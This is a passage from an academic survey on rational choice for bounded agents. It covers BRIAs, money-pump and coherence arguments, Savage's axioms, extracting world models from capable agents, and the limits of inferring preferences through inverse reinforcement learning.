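Oesterheld and colleagues proved that BRIAs exist by describing an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. If the hypothesis that promises 0.9 has a balance of 1 and wins when the digit is 0, it has only 0.1 left and can't beat a bid above 0.1 until it has more money.

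Hypotheses get their money from a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so none is permanently excluded. But the amount handed out per round shrinks to 0, and the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total handed out, which is only about 24 points by round 1,000,000.

Such accuracy can require a long wait. If the hundredth hypothesis on the list has won no auctions by round 1,000,000, its balance is about 0.0014. It might have to wait so long to bid 0.49 that the number of rounds would have more than 2,000 digits. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but permit larger overestimates.

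An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit needs slightly more time than that limit. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and could never test it.

### What a BRIA earns

The definition implies that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least some known amount in each round, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The same holds for options whose rewards are random with known averages, or are deterministic but look random to anyone with the agent's computing power.

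The first guarantee also covers the offer that led to a contradiction. A hypothesis that recommends option A and estimates its reward at 0.5 is always correct, so a BRIA must receive an average reward of at least 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take A in nearly every round. This conclusion requires no assumption about the reward B would have given in those rounds.

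Regret does need that number, and a deterministic agent can't keep its regret low here. If it takes A, then B would have given a reward of 1, and if it takes B, then A would have given 0.5, so its regret is 0.5 per round either way. Randomising can reduce regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that minimising regret can be a bad aim when agents randomise. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. That option is worth 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 is always worth p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is 0.75 at p = 1 and 0.25 at p = 0. Its regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0, so an agent that minimised regret would get the lowest possible expected reward. Decision theorists disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, and some would defend option 2, but the result is awkward for anyone who defines success as low regret.

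### Two agents in a game

Two BRIAs can also play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In each round, both get 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee at least 0.3 by defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a game allows a wide range of stable outcomes. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee alone, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it. Two BRIAs can therefore cooperate almost always, even though each considers only its reward in the current round, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. The paper also proves that any BRIA with even very simple hypotheses on its list averages at least 0.3 in the long run.

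In the construction behind the theorem, each agent could estimate 0.5 and test more ambitious hypotheses only in rare rounds in which the other player responds in the most damaging way. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 earns only 0.3 per test, so its record falls and the agent may reject it.

This allows cooperation, but it also shows how permissive the standard is. In the ordinary rounds, the other player cooperates and defecting would have earned a reward of 1, but the agent never tests the hypothesis in those rounds. The theorem also allows unfair outcomes. For example, one player could always cooperate and average 0.42 while the other defects 40% of the time and averages 0.82. The theorem does not predict which outcome two separately built agents would reach.

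Limits on computation can make cooperation possible in a different way. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players with limited memory in a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length. Players with unlimited memory always defect in equilibrium, but an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of internal states each player has is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

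### No verdict on a single decision

None of these guarantees determines what the agent should do about the 10^100th digit today. A BRIA has to learn to treat remote digits as even bets, but it may start with any other odds, and it can make any finite number of bad choices and still be a BRIA. Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this weakness because they think no theory could be used in practice to work out how best to use ten hours of computing time, or what odds to accept on an unproven conjecture.

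What the agent learns also depends on which problems keep coming up. Suppose the bets on π appear only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with routine choices in between. The agent could get every one of these bets wrong and hardly lower its average, like the slot-machine player who chose the bad machine on just those turns. A standard based on averages is therefore a poor guide to rare decisions, even if they matter most.

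A BRIA also ignores the effect of its choices on later rounds. It has to keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise high rewards, and the same kind of persistence led asymptotically optimal agents into traps.

### Inferring limits from mistakes

Psychologists who use *bounded rational analysis* ask what limits on a person would make their behaviour the best available to them. Knowing someone's limits also helps in judging their aims. In an example from Critch and Krueger, a law student with a poor memory who fails an exam probably lacked ability, while one with an excellent memory may not have cared about passing.

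In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends a method in which the researcher first models an ideal reasoner and looks for behaviour that doesn't fit the model. She then adds a constraint, such as limited memory, works out the best strategy under it, and looks for behaviour that still doesn't fit.

He argues for starting with the most rational model because it is easier to refute. A single answer that breaks Bayes' rule refutes the claim that people are ideal Bayesians. If people were in fact ideal, a researcher who assumed from the start that they fall short would never discover her mistake, because any number of correct answers leaves open the possibility that they will fail on a harder problem. Fleig-Goldstein extends this to a series of models with more and more constraints. If the models can be listed from fewest constraints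 to most, and collecting some data never prevents the collection of other data, then a researcher who adds constraints only when the data refute her current model will eventually reach the right model and never abandon it.

Russell and Subramanian fix the machine in advance, so a program can fail to make the best use of it. Fleig-Goldstein's method instead counts anything psychological that impairs performance as a constraint, including a tendency to use too little of one's available energy, so every agent is optimal relative to some set of constraints. He regards this as an advantage, because any error in the model must then lie in its claims about the constraints.

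That is reasonable in a method for studying minds, but it can't serve as a definition of a good decision. Someone who keeps giving up a sure 0.6 to bet on unpredictable digits of π would count as optimal, given whatever constraint causes the habit. Fleig-Goldstein allows one agent to be more rational than another only if its constraints are a proper subset of the other's, so an agent with a poor memory can't be ranked against one with little energy for thinking.

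## Deriving utilities and probabilities from consistent choices

One approach derives an agent's utilities and probabilities from its choices, so nobody has to supply them in advance. If the choices are consistent with one another in certain ways, some utilities and probabilities fit all of them.

### Utilities from lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived the utilities. Their theorem assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

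| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y when both give Z otherwise |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

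An agent satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Suppose the best outcome is a house, with a utility of 1, and the worst is nothing, with a utility of 0. The axioms imply that some chance of the house is as good to the agent as a car for certain. If that chance is 30%, the car has a utility of 0.3. A coin toss between the car and nothing is then as good as a 15% chance of the house, because replacing the car with a 30% chance of the house makes no difference to the agent. The toss therefore has a utility of 0.15, the average of 0.3 and 0.

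The theorem proves that we can describe a consistent agent as maximising expected utility, not that the agent calculates anything. We assign the car a utility of 0.3 because of how the agent chooses, so the 0.3 can't also explain the choice. *Ideal agent*, a page by Dovetail, a group that studies the structure of agents, adds that the theorem covers a collection of independent choices, not behaviour over time.

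### Probabilities as well

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived utilities and probabilities together from consistent choices. His agent chooses between acts, each of which gives some outcome in each state of the world. The agent is not told how likely the states are.

| Savage's axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive |
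| 2. Sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same outcome in some states, it doesn't matter to the choice what that outcome is |
| 3. Stable tastes | If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it does so in whichever states they might occur |
| 4. Stable odds | Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize |
| 5. Some preference | It prefers at least one outcome to another |
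| 6. Small events | If it prefers one act to another, we can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part doesn't reverse the preference |
| 7. Dominance | If it likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could give, it likes it at least as much as that other act (and likewise in reverse) |

If the agent satisfies all seven, we can again describe it as maximising expected utility, with probabilities that also come from its choices. Suppose it prefers a bet that pays a prize if it rains to holding 3 of the 10 tickets in a lottery for the same prize, but prefers holding 4 tickets to the bet. Its probability of rain is then between 0.3 and 0.4, and comparisons with lotteries that have more tickets narrow the range.

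Maximin agents break the second axiom when they bet on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A maximin agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, because there may be no black balls. If both bets also pay out on yellow, it prefers the bet on black, because black and yellow balls are certain to make up two thirds of the urn. Yellow pays the same under both bets, so by the sure-thing principle it shouldn't affect the choice. No single probability of black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

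### A world model implied by choices

An agent that acts repeatedly can affect what it later observes. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives probabilities for this case, taking the rewards as given.

The derivation begins with an event that the agent can't affect. A *contract* lists what the agent gains or loses under each possible result of the event. The agent must have a view on every contract, and it must accept a contract exactly when it would reject the reverse, with gains and losses swapped. It must also accept sums and positive multiples of contracts it accepts. It must accept any contract under which it can't lose, and never accept one under which it is certain to lose.

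With two possible results, each contract is a point on a plane, and these conditions put the acceptable contracts on one side of a straight line through the origin. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. Suppose the agent is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a contract that gains 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. The agent must then assign rain a probability of 1/4, because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. It will accept the contract if the gain rises to 4 and reject it if the gain falls to 2.

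If the agent's action can affect the result, the agent compares a contract under one action with a contract under another, and the same reasoning gives a set of probabilities for each action. Sunehag and Hutter treat a finite series of decisions as a single choice of policy. The agent's preferences after any history then fit some set of probabilities for its future observations, given its future actions. The agent therefore has an implicit probabilistic world model, even if it is a dog or a set of rules with no explicit probabilities.

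This conclusion requires preferences about every way of attaching rewards to events, and an agent with one task may not have them. To choose between two equally good and cheap pizza companies, an agent only needs to believe that one is more likely to arrive on time. The rule about multiples also requires an agent that accepts a bet that risks losing 1 to accept the same bet a million times larger. That is reasonable if the rewards are already utilities, but not if they are money.

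### Paying to go in a circle

The axioms themselves need a justification. The usual one is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Such arguments are called money-pump arguments.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A because the difference in pay is so large. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again. No utilities fit her preferences, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than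 A's.

If she knew that the dean would make just these three offers, she could avoid ending up with A and less money. She would see that if she swapped C for B, she would then pay to get A back. She prefers C to that outcome, so she would refuse to swap C for B.

In Gustafsson's improved version, the dean asks for the money first. He offers to end the meeting for $20 and let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses again, to swap A for C at no charge. She works backwards. She would accept the last offer, so the second is really a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is therefore a choice between keeping A for $20 and getting B for free. She likes A enough to pay $20 to have it instead of B, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

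A similar scheme works against some violations of independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with an extra coin toss that may leave the player with nothing.

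Suppose someone with these preferences holds the 45% gamble. If she wins the coin toss, she can swap her remaining 90% chance for a certain $1 million. She knows she would swap, so she effectively has a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers the 45% gamble, so under Gustafsson's scheme she pays a penny in advance to give up the right to swap. She could have had the same gamble for free by not swapping.

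The case for continuity is weaker. Someone violates continuity if she prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but refuses any risk of death for the second bar. She would pay a fixed amount to remove a risk of death, however small. She gets a lower risk in return, so Gustafsson says this is almost, but not quite, a money pump.

All these schemes fail unless the agent considers only the options still open at each step. An agent that planned to refuse every offer and kept to the plan would lose nothing. Gustafsson objects that it would then have to choose against its own preferences at some step, even though those preferences include everything it cares about. Infra-Bayesian agents do not satisfy his assumption, because their updating rule counts the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

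### The egg and the album

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money pumps don't establish completeness. In one of his examples, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

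Let A− be the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A and is offered B in exchange, it may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. If it is then offered A− for B, it may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A−. After both trades it has A−, which it considers worse than A, even though neither trade went against its preferences.

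Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent can keep B but can't take A−. A simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better, would also prevent the loss, but an agent that followed it without looking ahead would refuse to swap A for B even if it could next swap B for the egg plus a dollar.

Thornley also proves that his rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards. If the rule excluded one option for being worse than A and left only an even worse one, both would be worse than A by transitivity. An agent that foresaw this choice would not have given up A to reach it.

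Gustafsson gives a more elaborate money pump for completeness. The agent has a preferential gap between any version of A and any version of B. It starts with A and can stop by taking A−, which is A minus a dollar. If it refuses, it can stop by taking A−−, which is A minus two dollars. If it refuses again, it can stop by taking B. If it refuses that too, it has to choose between A and B−.

At the last step, the agent might take B−, so refusing B risks something worse and can't lead to anything better. A cautious agent would therefore take B. The second step is then effectively a choice between A−− and B, and the agent might choose either. So refusing A− at the start risks ending with A−− and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. The agent therefore takes A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

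Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. At the last step, the agent has turned down B, so it won't take B−. At the second step, it has turned down A−, so it won't take A−−. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, and the agent has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. By the time the agent chooses between A and B−, it can no longer have B, so he thinks B should be irrelevant, like any sunk cost. Thornley replies that rationality may not require the rule, but a capable agent has good reason to adopt it because it protects the agent without making it act against its preferences. This seems a good answer if we want to predict what such an agent will do, which is a different question from what rationality requires.

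Still, the rule could make the agent's preferences look more complete over time. Suppose it turns down the egg plus a dollar on Monday to keep the album, and turns down the album plus a dollar on Tuesday to keep the egg. No utilities fit both choices. But if the rule still applies to what the agent turned down on Monday, it forbids Tuesday's choice, because the egg is worse than the egg plus a dollar. The agent can make both choices only if it treats each day as a new problem.

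### From money pumps to predictions

Many people in AI safety have used these arguments to predict how very capable machines will behave. As Thornley describes it, their first premise is that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow *dominated strategies* unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another strategy would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced machines will not follow dominated strategies. If both premises are true, we can describe such machines as maximising expected utility.

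Yudkowsky and *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, both support the first premise. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with, because her trades don't fit any consistent value for an orange. He gives a similar argument for probabilities. Someone who assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails would value a promise of 0.8 apples if heads and 0.8 apples if tails at (0.6 + 0.7) × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, and so would give up a whole apple for a certain return of 0.8.

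Thornley denies that any theorem of the kind described in the first premise exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't refer to dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent with certain beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose, but they restrict only its beliefs, not its preferences. Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to be the real argument. Roughly, it shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky says that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem should exist, not proofs.

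Thornley seems right about the theorems, but some of the money-pump arguments work without completeness. He notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, and suspects that all of them fail without it. The arguments for the full axioms do fail, but Gustafsson's pumps against cyclic preferences and against Allais's pattern don't use completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences still has a reason to avoid both.

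The case for the second premise is that developers and competition will tend to remove wasteful behaviour. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but suggests that a very capable machine may look consistent to us because we can't find its remaining mistakes.

However, a money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences and can make the right offers, and removing every inconsistency may take more effort than it is worth. Companies let boards decide by majority vote, even though this can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank their options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Gustafsson thinks it is irrelevant how often anyone meets a money pump, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. That is a fair reply about what rationality requires, but anyone predicting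 a machine's behaviour needs to know how likely such situations are.

### Any behaviour fits

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out the objection that we might learn nothing about what a machine would do from knowing that it maximises expected utility. For any sequence of actions, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which the agent takes exactly those actions and 0 to every other history, so even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function.

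The objection also applies to the money-pump arguments. A traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home has not made a mistake if she wanted the trip. Similarly, the academic's preferences don't have to be cyclic if "contract A after three visits to the dean" is a different outcome from "contract A".

Gustafsson replies that two outcomes should be treated as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home if those are the only options, because staying would then be cowardly. He can treat cowardly and non-cowardly staying at home as separate outcomes, so his preferences don't form a cycle. The academic can't separate her outcomes by whether she was money-pumped, because Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that for its own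 sake.

With this restriction, the axioms rule out some behaviour. But the restriction requires a view about what it is reasonable to care about, and the original proposal was meant to test only consistency. Gustafsson accepts that this departs from a purely formal theory. Yudkowsky's example also needs an assumption about what Alice wants, because her trades are a mistake only if she would rather have more fruit.

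### When the state changes the utility

Choices also don't determine the probabilities if the utility of an outcome can depend on the state in which it occurs. In the opening example, there are two acts and two states, each state with a probability of 1/2. Doubling every utility in state 1 and lowering that state's probability to 1/3 leaves the ranking of the acts unchanged.

| | Probability of state 1 | A's utility in states 1 and 2 | B's utility in states 1 and 2 | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
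|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Rescaled | 1/3 | 20, 0 | 8, 4 | 6.67 | 5.33 |

An act's expected utility is the sum of each state's probability multiplied by the act's utility in that state. If two states each have probability 1/2, we can double the utilities in state 1 and halve its probability without changing these products. The probabilities are then 1/4 and 1/2, so we multiply both by 4/3 to make them add up to 1. This multiplies every act's expected utility by 4/3, so the choice between any two acts stays the same.

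Savage's axioms allow an outcome's utility to depend on the state. The third axiom requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but the differences in utility between them can be larger in one state than in another. His probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state.

Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. Suppose a man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and he would rather win $100 if she survives than win it on the toss of a fair coin. His bets could mean either that he thinks she has a better than even chance of surviving or that money would mean little to him if she died.

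Sunehag and Hutter describe a similar change for agents that choose policies. One can divide a policy's reward in each environment by the highest reward possible there, and multiply the environment's weight by that highest reward. This doesn't affect the agent's initial choice, but it can affect its choices after it updates its weights.

We can use either explanation to predict the husband's next bet. But a surgeon who wants to know whether the husband understands the risks needs some evidence or assumption beyond the bets, as does anyone inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

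## Recovering world models and goals from behaviour

An evaluator who knows that an agent gets good results at many different tasks has more evidence than the husband's surgeon, because the agent could hardly get those results with a false picture of its environment.

Suppose an evaluator can give a capable agent any goal and see what it does first. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the evaluator can then work out approximately how the agent's environment responds to actions.

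### Betting on a door

In their set-up, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current state. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it never acts at random.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

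The agent's *failure rate* δ is a form of regret. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. She gives the agent a goal that it can pursue in two ways. It first takes action L or action R, then presses the button ten times. If it chose L, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and if it chose R, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The agent has no other influence on the door, so only its first action matters, and that action is a bet on whether the door will open more than r times.

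If each press opens the door with probability 0.3, the chance of at most two openings in ten presses is about 38%, and the chance of at most three is about 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than r" when r is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most r" when r is 3 or more. The evaluator can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses, the agent switches at r = 30, which narrows the range to about 0.296 to 0.306. The evaluator can repeat this for every state, action and result to build a complete world model.

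An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the evaluator's estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, this gives the following limits.

| Failure rate | Largest error at depth 51 | Largest error at depth 451 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.290 | 0.097 |

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can therefore reveal as much as one with a failure rate of 0.1 if it keeps its 0.9 rate on goals about nine times as deep.

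The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a press causes an accident once in a thousand times, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can be good at all these goals and still have little idea of how likely the accident is.

An agent that is only good at reaching goals on its next step does not need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy gives no useful bound on the probability that any action will work.

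They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, their agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. But the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

### Whose model is it?

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a world model to plan.

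Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from agents that know more than their supervisors. But the evaluator needs to know the agent's failure rate, which compares the agent with the best possible policy. She usually can't calculate what that policy would achieve unless she already knows the environment.

She could instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own world model, whether or not that model is true. Savage's theorem also derives beliefs from choices, but it requires a preference between every pair of acts, while this version requires only the action the agent takes.

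### When the agent sometimes bets wrong

Nayebi (2026) drops several of these assumptions in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The agent may randomize its actions, and its regret only has to be low on average over the bets, so it can do very badly on a few of them.

The argument begins with a single bet that has two sides, exactly one of which will win. Let the *margin* m be the amount by which the better side's chance of winning exceeds 1/2, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Regret here means the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. Nayebi's lemma is

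regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

With a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.5, so regret is two thirds of w, the probability that the agent picks the wrong side. A regret of 0.05 then means that it picks the wrong side 7.5% of the time. The better side wins 75% of the time and the worse side 25%, so the agent's success rate is 0.925 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.7125. This is 95% of the optimal rate of 0.75, which matches a regret of 0.05.

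Low regret is much less informative if the bet is close to a coin toss. With a margin of 0.01, an agent that always picks the wrong side still has a regret of only about 0.04.

An agent that acts at random may not switch sharply from one bet to the other, so the evaluator instead adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than r" for every value of r, subtracts 0.5, and divides by the number of presses. For the perfect agent with 100 presses, this gives (30 − 0.5)/100, or 0.295.

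The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee, because deeper goals don't reduce one term in Nayebi's bound on the average error. That term is the average regret divided by a number less than 1. If one counts only margins of at least 0.25, an average regret of 0.05 contributes 0.075 to the bound however many times the agent presses the button. Under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, deeper goals can always make the error smaller.

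*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem in a similar direction and simplifies the goals. Ten presses can produce 1,024 sequences of the door opening or staying shut, and the original proof treats each sequence as a separate alternative. The newer proof needs goals with only two alternatives.

### Agents that can't see everything

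If the agent sees only part of the state, different hidden states can look the same to it. For this case, Nayebi tests the agent's predictions of its future observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether some event will occur if it carries out a given series of actions.

These bets reveal only which side the agent thinks more likely. It would bet the same way whether it gave the event a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To estimate that probability, the evaluator can offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, like the lottery tickets that measured a belief about rain. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that gives the event a probability of 0.72 prefers betting on the event to seven of the lotteries, so the estimate is 0.7. If the agent's average regret on these choices is 0.01,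 the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is at most 0.15.

Low regret can also require memory. Suppose a door opens 75% of the time after a green light and 25% of the time after a red one, and the light goes out before the agent bets. An agent that forgets the colour has to bet the same way in both cases. If the colours are equally common, its average regret is 1/3 whichever way it bets. An evaluator who sees a lower average regret can infer that the agent's memory retains something about the colour.

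She learns this only because she tested it. If none of the bets depended on the colour, an agent that forgot the colour would do just as well. Nayebi's theorems therefore apply only to distinctions that affect the results of the tasks.

They also don't recover counterfactuals in a strict sense. The evaluator can learn how likely each result is under each action, including actions the agent never takes, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. Perhaps every patient responds to exactly one of them, or perhaps half respond to both and half to neither. If a patient recovers after taking one medicine, the other would have failed in the first case and worked in the second. The cure rates are the same in both cases, so even an exact model of those rates can't show whether the other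 medicine would have worked.

### The player who wants to lose

In the methods described so far, the evaluator chooses the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues note that planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, while their procedure finds the environment from a goal and a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to find the goal, usually a reward function, from the environment and the policy.

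Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour requires an assumption about how its actions depend on that goal. Most methods assume that the agent usually takes the best action and makes random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, and a method that ignores this may treat a mistake as something the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an evaluator could infer without assuming that people are nearly rational. They assume the evaluator knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy.

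Suppose a chess player has one move that wins and another that loses. If she is rational and values winning at 1 and losing at −1, she picks the winning move because it has the higher value. If she instead values winning at −1 and losing at 1, but is anti-rational and always picks the move with the lowest value, she also picks the winning move.

The two reversals cancel in every position. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then

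(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The evaluator can't determine which player she is dealing with by watching more games, but someone who wants to help should help one of them win and the other lose.

Other pairs fit as well. Suppose the player usually wins but always falls for one particular trap.

| What she wants | How she chooses | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Well, except that she overlooks the trap | Warn her about the trap |
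| To lose | In exactly the reverse way | Help her lose |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever her reward function is | No help is needed |
| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly | Let her fall into the trap |

A helper can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret.

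### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann also tried using Occam's razor to choose between explanations of behaviour, measuring simplicity by program length. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols to the program, so a player who wants to lose but picks moves that work against that goal is about as simple to describe as one who wants to win and picks moves that help.

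The other pairs in the table may be simpler than the sensible one. We can calculate the player's moves from any pair that fits by adding a short instruction, so no such pair can be much simpler than the simplest description of the moves. "She makes these moves whatever her reward function is" adds very little to that description, so it is about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The sensible pair must also specify which moves are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proof, that this requires a lot of extra information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of this bias would need to explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their minds when someone argues with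 them.

As with universal priors, the comparison depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest code, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible.

One objection is that people routinely judge one another's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as nearly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that we can't learn them from observation alone. This seems right for observations of behaviour, but their argument leaves open whether evidence about how a brain or a program makes its choices would help. Even with that evidence, someone would have to decide which part of the process counts as the goal.

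### What remains ambiguous when the planner is known

If we know the planner, we can rule out the explanation that the player wants to lose, but several reward functions may still fit the behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones, assuming unlimited data.

Mistakes can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If she always chooses tea over coffee, we learn only that she prefers tea. Under a common model of random mistakes, called *Boltzmann rationality*, the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their value to her. If she chooses tea 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and we can calculate the difference in value, up to a scale that depends on how prone she is to mistakes. This works only if her mistakes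 follow the model.

For an agent that acts repeatedly, two kinds of change to the reward function leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour the same. One is *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and a penalty of equal discounted value for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent could gain 9 points on entering a room and lose 10 on leaving at the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain.

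The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, worth 10 and 0. An evaluator might instead infer rewards of −90 and 100. Both pairs average 5, so they lead to the same behaviour, and no further data from the same environment can show which is right.

This matters if someone uses the inferred rewards in a new environment. If the first result has a probability of 0.6 there, the action's true value is 6, but its inferred value is 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 100 = −14. An agent with the inferred rewards would choose a certain reward of 3 over this action. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities change at all, the inferred rewards could give an action any average value. The proof requires rewards to depend on an action's result, not just on the action.

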